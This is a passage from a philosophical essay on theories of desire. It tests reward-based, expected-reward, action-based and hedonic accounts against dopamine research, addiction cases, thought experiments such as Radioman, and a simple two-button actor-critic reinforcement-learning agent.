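Pober introduces the theory with two cases. Marge has never eaten frog legs, believes she will hate them and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Pober's interpretation, Marge's reward system expected no reward and received one, while Homer's expected a reward and received none.

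The original theory seems to imply that Marge had desired frog legs all along and that Homer had not desired a Milky Way since childhood. It is more natural to say that Marge acquired her desire at the dinner and that Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken but did not know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober accepts that they could reply this way and does not rest the theory on the two cases.

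Marge's expectation was a belief, while Homer's was lower-level and showed in his watering mouth. Only the lower-level kind counts as desire for Pober. If the smell of garlic butter had already raised the prediction in Marge's reward system while she still believed she would hate the dish, she would have desired it before the first bite on Pober's theory too.

The agent with two buttons can be like either Marge or Homer. Its reward function, which sets how much reward each event brings, corresponds to received reward, and its critic corresponds to expected reward. On the first trial, the agent is like Marge because the critic predicts 0 and the drink brings 1. To make it like Homer, a designer could train it fully and then change the reward for the drink to 0. The next drink would produce a δ of 0 − 1 = −1.

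On the original theory, the agent desires juice before it has ever had any, and stops desiring it when the designer changes the number. On Pober's theory, the agent acquires the desire with its first drink, when V(juice) rises to 0.5, and loses it gradually as disappointing drinks lower V(juice) from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The theories agree about an ordinary trained agent whose predictions are accurate.

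### What the monkeys' neurons did

The main evidence about the two streams comes from recordings in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a task in which a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of juice. Early on, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its normal rate at exactly the time the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

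The review *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* reports the same transfer from reward to cue in rodents. Pober discusses a version in which monkeys had two levers, only one of which brought apple juice. This is almost exactly the two-button agent's task.

The agent's δ behaves like the monkeys' neurons. Suppose a long wait precedes each light, so the critic's prediction during the wait is close to 0. After training, the light produces a δ of about 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. The drink produces 1 − 1 = 0, and a missing drink produces 0 − 1 = −1.

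Pober distinguishes two ways events can exceed expectations, both of which make δ positive. Something may be more rewarding than the animal predicted, as the frog legs were. Or a cue may appear and raise the prediction, even though the animal had not misjudged anything.

The recorded bursts match δ, the change in prediction at the light, whereas V(light) stays at 0.9 for as long as the light is the agent's current state. The recordings are therefore good evidence that a trained monkey's expectations rise when it sees the light, but much weaker evidence that those expectations move its arm.

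### The timing argument

Pober's main argument is about timing. A monkey's occurrent desire for juice has to get it to press the lever, so the desire must take effect before the juice arrives. The received-reward stream responds to the juice only when it arrives, but the expected-reward stream responds as soon as the light comes on. So if occurrent desires are activity in the reward system at all, they must be activity in the expected-reward stream.

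Pober then extends the argument from occurrent desires to standing ones, comparing a standing desire to a light bulb and an occurrent desire to the bulb being on. The state that becomes active before the juice arrives belongs to the expected-reward stream, so Pober concludes that the standing desire belongs there too.

Arpaly and Schroeder could resist this last step by saying that the monkey's desire is whatever makes juice rewarding to it, that this produces expectations over many trials, and that the expectations then move the monkey. The desire would explain the reaching as one of Dretske's structuring causes. But then the monkey's desire for juice would be inactive when the monkey reaches for the lever. This is awkward for a theory that also has to explain occurrent desires, and Pober is right to raise this objection.

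Some evidence connects expected reward with action in animals. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the dopamine response to a cue is larger when the animal reacts faster. Schultz and colleagues also mention models in which the dopamine signal influences the current choice as well as training later ones. However, the link with reaction time is only a correlation, so something else could cause both.

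### Can a desire be false?

Arpaly and Schroeder reject the idea that desires belong in the expected-reward stream, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. If a monkey expects juice and gets none, its prediction was false, but it would be odd to call its desire for juice false. They think the received-reward signal avoids this problem because it constitutes the amount of reward the animal is getting, rather than representing it, and so cannot be false.

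Behind this lies the idea of direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire, an assumption that Lauria and Deonna list among the dogmas about desire. (Philosophers use the labels "mind-to-world" and "world-to-mind" in opposite senses, so it is safer to avoid them.)

Pober replies with a distinction from Bence Nanay's *Mental Imagery* (2023) between intrinsic direction of fit, which concerns how a representation relates to what it represents, and extrinsic direction of fit, which concerns how someone uses the representation. Suppose a woman both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Her belief and desire have the same content, which the weather will make true or false. If she wakes to a grey sky, she should give up the belief but need not give up the desire, and if she had a machine that controlled the weather,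 she should use it, other things being equal. Belief and desire therefore differ in their extrinsic direction of fit, and a desire can have the content of a prediction. Pober adds that Schroeder himself thinks beliefs and desires get their contents from the same representational capacities.

This answers the objection as Arpaly and Schroeder put it, but it leads to a harder one. If the difference lies in use, then it matters how the reward system uses its predictions, and a critic revises them whenever they turn out wrong, which makes them very much like beliefs. If the juice supply breaks, the trained agent sees the juice but never gets to drink it, and after three such trials V(juice) has fallen from 1 to 0.125. On Pober's theory, the agent has nearly stopped desiring juice simply because it couldn't get any, whereas people usually still want tea when the shop runs out.

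Pober could reply that predictions of reward are desires because they also guide action. That may well be true of monkeys, but whether it is true of the agent depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

### Addiction and blame

The choice between the streams also affects how much blame addicts deserve. Arpaly and Schroeder think that praise and blame depend on the intrinsic desires a person acts from. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats their example of someone who leaves infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. This is terrible, but most people would probably think even worse of someone who did it to watch a football match.

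Part of Arpaly and Schroeder's explanation draws on 1998 work by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson. As Pober presents it, an addict's reward system consistently overestimates how much reward the drug will bring. The overestimate occurs in the expected-reward stream, so on the original theory it makes the addict's behaviour more forceful without strengthening the desire. The addict who leaves the children in the car therefore wants cocaine less than the behaviour suggests, and is less to blame than someone whose desire was that strong. If Pober is right, the inflated expectation is the desire, and this excuse fails. Pober leaves open whether addicts have other excuses.

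Ordinarily, if V(juice) rises above 1 when a drink is worth 1, each drink produces a negative δ, which lowers V(juice) again. The review explains that addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so learning never reaches its usual equilibrium. A comparable fault in the agent would keep δ at the drink from falling below 0.2. Once V(juice) had reached 0.8, each further drink would raise it by another 0.1, without limit. On the original theory, the agent's desire would stay the same because the reward for the drink would still be 1, but on Pober's it would keep growing.

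The reviewer reaches a conclusion close to Pober's for different reasons. Strong desires in general, not just cravings, take up more and more attention when they go unsatisfied, and there is little reason to think that an addict's cravings are out of proportion to the desire. The reviewer also doubts Arpaly and Schroeder's other excuse, that addicts act from habit. People can often stop a tic once someone points it out, which is not true of addiction, and cruelty does not become more excusable when it becomes habitual. A better excuse, which Pober could accept, might be that the addict's desire is strong enough to overwhelm self-control.

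Haas defends a valuational theory that doesn't choose between the streams. It holds that to desire something is to unconsciously attribute either reward or expected value to it. One advantage is that it covers instrumental desires, such as wanting to grind the coffee beans. But in an addict, the two streams give different measures of how good the drug is, so a theory that accepts both still needs to specify which one sets the strength of the desire.

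The dispute depends on a debatable reading of the neuroscience. Pober acknowledges in a footnote that Berridge and Robinson do not think these brain structures compute expected and received reward, and that talk of overestimates is a translation of their findings. On Berridge's account, the drug becomes more attractive, which need not involve a mistaken prediction. If Berridge is right, the question is whether that attraction is a desire, and choosing between the two reward signals does not answer it.

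### Where the reward function is

The original theory has a problem with artificial agents that Pober's largely avoids. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. They always count the computation of reward as external, even if it happens inside the same body, because it defines the agent's task. So if a desire for juice is whatever makes juice a reward, the desire may lie outside the agent, for instance in a few lines of training code. If a trainer presses a key to send the agent a 1 whenever it gets juice, the desire could even lie partly in the trainer, whose decision to press the key is part of what makes juice a reward.

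The problem is less serious for animals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call it "seriously misleading" to picture an animal's rewards as coming from the world around it. They place the source of all its reward signals inside the animal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add that "reward signal" would be a better name for the number, since psychologists use "reward" for objects and events. (They also call the source of this signal a "critic", and warn readers not to confuse it with the adaptive critic inside the agent, which makes the predictions.)

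An experiment in the 2009 paper shows how the original theory could apply to an agent with its own reward function. Simulated agents lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Their fitness went up only when they were not hungry, but they could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions to find which led to the greatest fitness. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. If this function is part of the agent, a hungry agent has an intrinsic aversion to thirst on the original theory. This seems sensible, and it distinguishes what the agent wants from what it was designed for.

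Including the reward function in the agent still needs justification, and Sutton and Barto allow different boundaries for different purposes. The problem also partly affects the critic. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) points out that value functions depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a pre-processing step makes cups of juice and cups of water look identical, and half the cups contain juice. If the step belongs to the environment, 0.5 is the correct prediction for a cup. If it belongs to the agent, a cup of juice is worth 1 and a cup of water is worth 0, so a prediction of 0.5 is wrong for both.

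In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what reward corresponds to in humans. In the standard theory, reward updates an agent's values and is also what the agent tries to maximise. Innate signals from food, sex and bodily harm could update people's values. But if people also aimed at these signals, science and love would only be means to them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signals. Acquired goals, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture, are more plausible aims, but people presumably learn them, and that learning would already need something to aim at. Haas quotes a related puzzle from Juechems and Summerfield, whose 2019 paper the talk cites. On their account, an animal has to infer for itself how good the taste of an apple is.

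De Font-Reaulx's solution is to distinguish reward signals from what the mind tries to maximise, a quantity called basic value. Reward signals are evidence about basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Other evidence can also count. For example, someone who reads that a donut has 600 calories may want it less without taking another bite.

If this is right, a reward signal can be misleading, which undermines Arpaly and Schroeder's reason for thinking that received reward is a better candidate for desire than a prediction is. The mind's estimates of value would also look more like desires than the signals that train them do, as Pober would expect. However, de Font-Reaulx concludes that every motivational state aims at expected basic value, which leaves little room for an intrinsic desire for juice in particular. The proposal also does not change anything for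 the agent with two buttons. That agent's reward of 1 is not evidence of some further good, because in the standard algorithm the same number is both the training signal and the target.

### What a single number is about

Expected reward also has a problem, because the critic outputs a single number, which does not specify an object. Schultz and colleagues report that the bursts of the monkeys' dopamine neurons likewise did not differ between a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that responses to cues also do not differ between a likely small reward and an unlikely large one of the same expected value. In the agent, a V(light) of 0.9 could reflect a certain drink worth 1 or an even chance of a drink worth 2, and the drink could just as well be water.

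What the agent desires must therefore depend on which states the critic responds to. But after training, the critic responds almost as strongly to the light as to the juice, with values of about 0.9 and 1. Pober would say that the agent desires the juice and that the light is only a cue for it. On Pober's account, this is true only if the system has a real connection between its representations of the cue and the thing desired.

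A basic critic has no such connection. V(juice) helped to raise V(light) during training, but the finished table contains only the two numbers, not where they came from. If someone changed V(juice) to 0, V(light) would remain at 0.9 until the agent next pressed left. Only an observer who knew the task could trace the 0.9 back to the juice. The agent expects reward when the light comes on, as Pober's theory requires, but it does not satisfy Pober's full definition of a desire for juice.

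### Does the timing argument apply to the agent?

After training, V(light) is about 0.9 while the light is on, before any drink has arrived. The timing argument therefore seems to fit the agent, but the policy does not use V(light) when it selects a button.

Pober reaches the conclusion by elimination. If desires are states of the reward system, and only one of its two streams is active early enough to cause the action, then that stream must contain the desire. In the agent, however, the component that selects the action belongs to neither stream. The critic's prediction occurs early enough to cause the action, but the choice does not depend on it.

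Singh and colleagues describe reinforcement learning agents as making decisions that lead to states with higher values. This is true of the agents in their own experiment, which compare stored values for the available actions. Expected reward may also guide monkeys' choices. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, in some recordings an animal's dopamine response to a set of options reflected the reward it was about to choose. If expected reward does guide an animal's choices, the timing argument works for that animal, as it would for an artificial agent that consulted its critic before acting.

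Pober reasonably requires a desire to be active before its object arrives, but in the standard actor-critic agent only the policy meets this requirement.

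## The case for motivation as the essential role

The policy controls the choice of button, which seems to favour the action-based theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the theory with a remark of Elizabeth Anscombe's: "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." The theory refers to dispositions to act, because people do not always try to get what they want. In the Encyclopedia's example, Janet craves a yellow mango when she has run out of them and isn't willing to go shopping. She is not trying to get one, but she is disposed to, since she would if it were more convenient.

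The simple form of the theory requires only a disposition to bring about what one desires. Michael Smith defends a version that adds beliefs. If Janet desires a mango, she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one, whether that means going to the fridge, the shop or a friend. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend a third version, on which desires have the function of producing action. A state can have a function that it fails to perform, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood when it can't pump properly.

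The simple form suggests that the policy is the desire, since the preferences alone determine how likely the agent is to press each button. But besides producing the drink, pressing left makes the button click and wears it down a little. The agent is disposed to act in a way that brings about all three effects, and nothing in the policy distinguishes the drink from the other two.

### Replacing the critic

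Suppose the agent has trained until it presses left with probability 0.90, so its two preferences differ by about 2.20. Someone then overwrites the critic, setting V(light) to 0 and V(juice) to −1. The critic now predicts that the juice will be bad. When the light next comes on, the agent still presses left with probability 0.90.

If it does press left, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. With an actor step size of 1, the preference for left falls by 0.9 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.09, and the preference for right rises by the same amount. The difference between them shrinks to about 2.02, and the probability of left falls to about 0.88.

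The probability of pressing left recovers only if the critic can still learn. If it can, the drink brings a reward of 1 where the critic predicted −1, so V(juice) rises to 0, and the next left press raises the probability back to about 0.89. But if someone holds the critic's values at 0 and −1, every left press produces another error of −0.9. After seven left presses the probability is down to 0.38, although each of them led to a drink worth 1.

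The agent thus acts on its policy, which the critic changes over time. The theories disagree about what happens to the agent's desire for juice. On the simple action-based theory, the agent wants juice as much just after the overwriting as before, and then gradually stops wanting it. On Pober's theory, the desire disappears as soon as V(juice) becomes −1, so the agent will very probably press next for something it no longer desires. On the original reward-based theory, the desire survives even the seventh press, because juice is still just as rewarding.

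The action-based theory most naturally explains the next press. Someone who favours the critic could reply that dispositions can take time to show, and that an agent with a fixed critic of this kind has a long-term disposition to avoid juice. That is true, but something can reliably change a person's desires later without being a desire now. For example, a smoker who will lose all interest in cigarettes after hypnosis next week may still badly want one today.

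The heroin example makes a similar point about people. The commenter who raised it added that their history has left them not valuing heroin, and that this is stored in the actor. The post's author replied that when people think about where an action would lead, the critic evaluates the outcomes they predict. On this view, the critic gives someone who pictures an addict's life a good reason to avoid heroin. Both may well be right about people, but the agent with two buttons cannot picture anything, so only the commenter's explanation can apply to it.

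The exchange uses "critic" loosely enough to include the source of reward, which obscures the difference between reward and predicted reward. An untried drug, like Marge's frog legs, can be very rewarding even though the critic predicts no reward from it. The heroin example is therefore a problem for the view that people desire whatever would reward them, but not for Pober, who can say that a person whose reward system predicts no reward from heroin does not desire it. The overwritten critic is a better test of Pober's theory, because in that case the critic's prediction does not match what the agent does.

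### Acting without wanting

The action-based theory would still be wrong if someone could be disposed to bring something about without wanting it. Warren Quinn's best-known example is a man, whom philosophers call Radioman, in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear anything. Quinn thinks this bare disposition does not make sense of what Radioman does, even from his own point of view. Smith's version of the theory does not avoid this problem, since Radioman may be willing to look for a plug if he believes the radio needs one.

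In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, the introduction to their collection, Lauria and Deonna (2017) report that two contributors, Graham Oddie and Daniel Friedrich, share the intuition that Radioman has no desire to turn on radios. Oddie and Friedrich conclude that a desire must involve seeing something good in its object. But Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in another chapter, argue that Radioman's behaviour would be just as bizarre if he believed that turning on radios was good in itself, and he would have a bizarre belief as well. The same would be true if turning on radios merely seemed good to him.

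This is a good reply to Oddie and Friedrich, but it does not show that Radioman has a desire. He may lack something else, such as pleasure in radios being on. Or he may want radios to be on, and the case is puzzling only because nobody can see why he would. Intuitions about such an odd case are weak evidence either way.

The trained policy is much like Radioman, since it produces left presses without evaluating them. The agent also has a critic that predicts 1 for the juice, but this prediction plays no part in the choice. If someone overwrites it with −1, the agent is just as likely to press left on the next trial. So if an evaluation must play a part in the choice to turn a mere disposition into a desire, the critic's prediction does not qualify.

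Ordinary habits are a more familiar problem. Suppose Nora moves her cups to a new cupboard and keeps opening the old one for the next week. She has a disposition to open it, so on the simple theory she desires to open it. Smith's version avoids this result because Nora knows the cups are no longer there and would not take any other steps to get the old cupboard open.

Dennis Stampe's tennis player is a problem for Smith's version too. She believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the thought makes her so nervous that she becomes disposed to serve in just that way. So she is disposed to do something she believes will produce a double fault, even though she very much wants to avoid one. Millikan and Papineau can reply that causing double faults is not the function of her belief. Smith can also reply that his definition requires a disposition to do "whatever" she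 believes will produce a double fault. Someone who wanted to double fault would be happy to hit both balls over the fence, but the nervous player is not inclined to do that.

Other critics think that desires are not the only states that move people to act. If judging that one ought to visit a sick aunt can move a person to go without any desire to, Smith's definition wrongly counts the judgment as a desire. The Encyclopedia mentions that defenders can deny that a mere belief about what is good ever moves anyone, or can add a requirement to the definition, such as a disposition to pleasure. Defenders who give the second reply concede that motivation alone is not enough to make a state a desire.

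### Wanting what no action could bring about

The theory would also be wrong if someone could want something without being disposed to do anything about it. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers seem to be like this. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, sensations and emotions, but they are by nature incapable of any behaviour. They cannot even perform mental acts, such as deliberately picturing snow. Strawson thinks they can still want the weather to be one way or another.

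The machine most like a Weather Watcher is a critic without an actor. It would closely resemble the creature that learns from sunny days but can neither move nor feel. On the action-based theory, such a machine could not have desires. This is easier to accept than the same conclusion about the Weather Watchers, presumably because the machine, unlike them, has no feelings about the weather.

Schroeder imagines a less fanciful case, an ancient Greek mathematician (Döring and Eker call him Pythagoras) who very much wants π to be irrational but knows he cannot do anything about it. Schroeder also describes someone who wants a committee to decide in his favour without any intervention from him. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007) adds desires about the past, about events on other planets and about what it is like to be a bat.

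Döring and Eker reply that these people do have dispositions to act. If Pythagoras came to believe that some action would help to make π irrational, he would take it, other things being equal. The man with the committee would avoid interfering, and if he heard that his well-connected uncle was about to make some phone calls, he would ask him not to. This last point is convincing, because not interfering and stopping others from interfering are both ways of acting on a desire.

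Döring and Eker make a similar claim about a Weather Watcher called Wendy, who longs for snow and dislikes rain. If she believed that imagining snow would bring snow, and could imagine things at will, she would imagine snow. She would not imagine rain if she believed the same about rain. They conclude that she has a disposition to act, although it can never manifest.

But an account of dispositions that allows any condition attributes far too many of them. As Milligan points out, a person would be disposed to create universes if they became a god whose powers served that purpose. Milligan endorses Strawson's rule that the conditions must not include turning the thing into an agent. Without this rule, a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde* if something first organised it into a person. The rule seems to exclude Wendy's disposition as well, because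 giving her the power to imagine things at will would make her an agent for the first time.

Döring and Eker could answer that Wendy, unlike the chemicals, already has a mind that favours snow. That is surely why the claim about snow sounds true and the one about rain sounds false. But then her attitude to snow explains what she would do if she could act, so it is hard to see how the attitude could consist in a disposition to do it.

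Their other reply is that Pythagoras and the Weather Watchers have wishes, not desires. On their view, people cannot desire something if they believe that nothing they could do would contribute to it. A person can think it would have been wonderful if Mozart had lived into his late seventies, and can wish he had, but cannot desire it.

This seems about right for Mozart, but Milligan's example of bereavement is harder to treat this way. A widow may want her husband back more than anything while knowing that nothing can be done, and it seems wrong to say that she doesn't really want this. Milligan adds that the bereaved usually do have some dispositions to act, though not in ways that would bring the person back. People can also come to care about an otherwise idle matter for someone else's sake. In another example, a man's close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on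 a distant planet is H₂O. If the man wants his friend to be right and understands what the paper claims, then he wants the substance to be H₂O, although the planet doesn't otherwise interest him.

A defender of the motivational theory can still call all of these states wishes rather than desires. But people use the word "want" for the widow's state as readily as for Janet's, and the two states have much the same connection to pleasure and pain. If a wish differs from a desire only in that the person sees no way to act on it, this reply comes close to assuming that action is essential to desire, which the defender was supposed to show.

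### A policy without beliefs about means

The actor-critic agent in this example is model-free, which means it uses learned tendencies or values to choose actions without predicting what each action would lead to. It therefore seems to lack the beliefs that Smith's version requires.

One way to check is to swap the wires behind the buttons, so that pressing right delivers juice and pressing left delivers nothing. If Nora learns that someone has moved the tea to another shelf, she reaches for that shelf the first time. The agent, however, can learn of the change only by pressing and getting no juice, so on the next trial it will still press left with a probability of 0.90. With V(light) at 0.9, the first press that brings no juice produces an error of −0.9 and lowers the probability of pressing left to about 0.88.

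The agent would have the same preference for left if left had brought water with the same reward, which counts against treating the preference as a belief that left brings juice. Unlike a belief about means, the preference also cannot combine with new information about the wires, or with a different desire, to produce a different action.

Smith's version may require too much. McGinn, in *Action Explanation*, argues that some agents have no beliefs and that others act without forming beliefs about means. If so, the agent's presses can be actions even though it lacks beliefs about means. But McGinn also denies that desire prompts every action, so this argument does not settle whether the agent wants anything.

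A similar argument supports attributing intentions to model-free agents. People often act quickly, without deliberating, and we still count their actions as intentional. A driver who brakes for a child in the road does so intentionally, even though she has not compared the alternatives. If intention does not require planning, perhaps a model-free agent can have fast intentions like hers. But the comparison is limited, because the driver also knows what braking is for. If a warning light showed that the brakes had failed, she would stop pumping the brake and reach for the handbrake.

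### What makes the agent an agent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what separates the simplest agents from things that are not agents. Butlin starts from Dretske's idea that learning links an inner state to a movement. On Butlin's reading, the movement is an action if learning forms this link partly because the state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, because its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view and pecking in that state has been rewarded.

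Butlin thinks this condition is too broad. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets it. During training, some internal pattern comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the network learns to respond to that pattern with the label "panda". But it does not seem to be pursuing anything. Its training procedure gives it the right answer for each image, and its answer has no effect on which image comes next.

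Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. It must respond to how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and must have the function of increasing some form of feedback, such as reward, over a series of steps. The agent with two buttons meets this requirement. On its second trial, pressing the left button brought no reward itself, but the actor strengthened the tendency to press it because doing so led to the juice.

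The requirement has some odd results. If pressing left delivered the drink immediately and ended the trial, the agent would be solving a bandit problem, in which actions bring different rewards but do not change the situation. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. It is hard to believe that agency depends on whether the drink arrives with the press or one step later. Butlin also denies agency to a system that perfectly imitates a reinforcement learning agent but was trained by being given the right answers. But an agent that has stopped learning remains an agent, because its outputs still come from the right kind of history.

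This history could help the action-based theory with the problem of the click. The agent keeps pressing left because earlier presses led to juice and its reward, while the clicks did nothing to strengthen the tendency. On the version of the theory that appeals to functions, one can therefore say that the preference for left has the function of bringing about the drink, whereas the simple version gives no basis for saying that the agent wants juice in particular. (Butlin's own account attributes the more general goal of greater reward to the whole agent.) But the functional version makes the object of the desire depend on how the agent learned. If someone typed the same preferences into a new agent, those preferences would not have got that function from learning.

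Butlin also does not claim to have found desires. The account of goals is explicitly not about what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed as opposed to habitual. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that a different kind of agent, one that uses a model of its environment to search ahead, can do something closer to this, which may reasonably be called acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter and makes the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions essential to agency itself, so the system with two buttons would not be an agent at all.

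### Hunger and the need for salt

The bare algorithm also leaves out much of what motivates an animal. In 2001, Dayan argued in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the standard model deals mainly with choices between several actions, whereas an animal often has only one natural response to a stimulus and has to decide whether it is worth making. For example, a rat eats the food pellet in front of it if it is hungry but not if it is full. The agent with two buttons has nothing equivalent to being full, so it is as likely to press left after its fiftieth drink in a row as it was just before.

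A designer could add thirst to the description of the agent's situation, so that "light on, thirsty" and "light on, not thirsty" were different states. But an agent that stored its preferences in a simple table would have to learn them separately for each state. If it had trained only while thirsty, it would choose at random the first time it wasn't thirsty.

In a 1989 experiment that Dayan describes, Berridge and Schulkin gave rats sugar and salt solutions, one flavoured bitter and the other sour. They then induced a strong need for salt, for the first time in the animals' lives, and offered them the two flavours in plain water. The rats preferred the flavour that had come with salt, and their reactions suggested that they now liked it, though they had treated it as unpleasant before the pairing. They had had no chance to learn that the flavour was worth having in their new condition, and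 in the standard model a new need can change behaviour only through such learning.

Another experiment, by Balleine and colleagues, shows that an animal can stay motivated to take one step toward food while losing much of its motivation to take the next. Hungry rats learned to perform one action and then a second to get a food pellet. The experimenters later tested some of the rats hungry and others full, without giving them any pellets. The full rats performed the first action as often as the hungry ones, but the second much less. If the full rats had previously eaten some of the pellets in that state, they were reluctant to perform the first action too.

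It is hard to say whether a full rat in the first test wanted a pellet, because its first action suggests that it did and its second suggests that it did not. A defender of the action-based theory could say that the rat had a weak desire, or that the first action had become like Nora's reaching for the old cupboard. Dayan reports that Dickinson and Balleine instead think a different motivational system controls each action. In their view, the system behind the second action responds to fullness at once, while the system behind the first responds only after the rat has experienced the food while full. If they are right, "what the animal is disposed to do" covers at least two kinds of state.

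The standard model also doesn't explain how fast or forcefully an animal acts. Animals already working for one reward speed up when a cue for reward appears, even if the cue predicts a different reward. To explain this, Dayan proposed a model in which the prediction error affects the vigour of habits as well as driving learning. Overwriting the critic didn't change the agent's next press. But in an animal that worked as Dayan proposed, setting V(light) to 0 would remove the burst of prediction error that normally comes with the light, so a habitual press could be weaker on the next trial.

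## Which signal could play the role of pleasure

Someone looking for pleasure in the agent with two buttons might be asking whether some component does the job pleasure does in people, or whether anything feels good to the agent. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, separates these questions with the notion of functional valence. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of states such as pains, moods and tastes. A state has functional valence if it has the causes and effects of a pleasant or unpleasant state, whether or not anyone feels it. Finding functional valence in a machine would therefore leave open whether the machine feels anything.

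Williams collects some marks of functional valence from philosophy and psychology. A valenced state happens at a particular time, like the pain of a stubbed toe, and is not just stored in memory. It is positive or negative to some degree. It leads the agent to seek more or less of something, and sometimes to act on the feeling itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache. It also has to be the agent's own state, since thinking that a friend is upset is different from being upset.

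### Pleasure before desire, or after it

On hedonic theories, whatever plays the role of pleasure is what makes a state a desire. Morillo's version identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, so it has trouble with standing desires, which Ben still has while he sleeps even though he has no such episode. Galen Strawson instead linked desire to being pleased if something comes about and unhappy if it does not. Smithies turns this into a definition in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*: to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe you have it, or displeased when you believe you do not.

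Smithies then argues that belief is the wrong trigger. Charlotte wants to watch bossaball, an obscure sport, but only because she does not know whether she will ever get the chance. As soon as she believes that she will, or that she won't, she loses interest. So she is not disposed to be pleased when she believes that her desire will be satisfied, yet she wants to watch bossaball now and enjoys the thought of it. Smithies concludes that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine its absence. More pleasure means a stronger desire. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena is miserable because Demetrius does not love her, but she feels pleasure when she imagines that he does.

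This theory explains how people usually know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel. It also explains what is missing in Radioman, who takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on, and so has no reason to turn one on.

David Lewis's madman is a harder case. His pain feels just like ours but motivates him to keep his hand over the flame. Smithies thinks the madman wants the pain to stop, although he acts to prolong it, which is plausible if the pain does feel the same. But by the marks Williams lists, the madman's state has the motivational role of a pleasure. The case therefore supports a theory about how pleasure feels, but it does not help us decide which component of a machine plays the role of pleasure.

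The theory may also imply that people have desires they lack. Someone might enjoy imagining a life alone in the woods, without work or family, and deny wanting it. Smithies replies that this person does have some desire for that life, but has much stronger desires that outweigh it. This reply is acceptable in this case, but it implies that enjoying any daydream, however idle, is evidence of a desire.

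The agent with two buttons cannot imagine anything. Its critic produces V(juice) only when juice is in view, so on Smithies's theory the agent has no desires, whichever signal is the best candidate for pleasure. On Strawson's version, the agent would need only to be pleased when the drink arrives. Once the agent is fully trained, whether the drink pleases it depends on whether pleasure is reward or δ.

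In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder explains pleasure in terms of desire. He argues that pleasure represents a change in how well one's desires are satisfied, relative to what one expected. This representation can be wrong, as when a drug makes someone feel that things are going wonderfully though none of her desires is any better satisfied. Of the numbers in the agent, δ best fits Schroeder's description of pleasure, since it is positive when things go better than predicted. But Schroeder treats pleasure as an effect of the learning signal. In the agent, δ is the learning signal, and its only effect is to adjust the critic and the actor. So either δ is both the learning signal and pleasure, or the agent has a learning signal but no pleasure.

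A study of morphine by Lamb and colleagues (1991) gives one reason to distinguish learning from pleasure. Volunteers with a history of heroin use could earn injections by pressing a lever. At a low dose they kept working for the drug, although they rated its effects no differently from those of a placebo. This is a difficulty for Morillo, because the drug reinforced the pressing without any pleasure that the volunteers reported, though a pleasure too slight to report might still have kept them pressing. Rats without a reward system are the reverse case, because they still enjoy tastes.

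### Three signals that peak at different moments

The plausible candidates in the agent are the reward received, the critic's predicted value and the prediction error. They are easy to confuse because all three tend to be high when things go well, but in a fully trained agent each peaks at a different moment. In the following table, a long wait precedes the light, and "predicted value" means the value of the state the agent has just entered. The last row covers a different, hypothetical task, in which the trial ends with a shock worth −1 that the critic fully predicts.

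| Event | Reward received | Predicted value | Prediction error δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The juice comes into view | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The drink arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The drink fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| An expected shock arrives | −1 | 0 | 0 |

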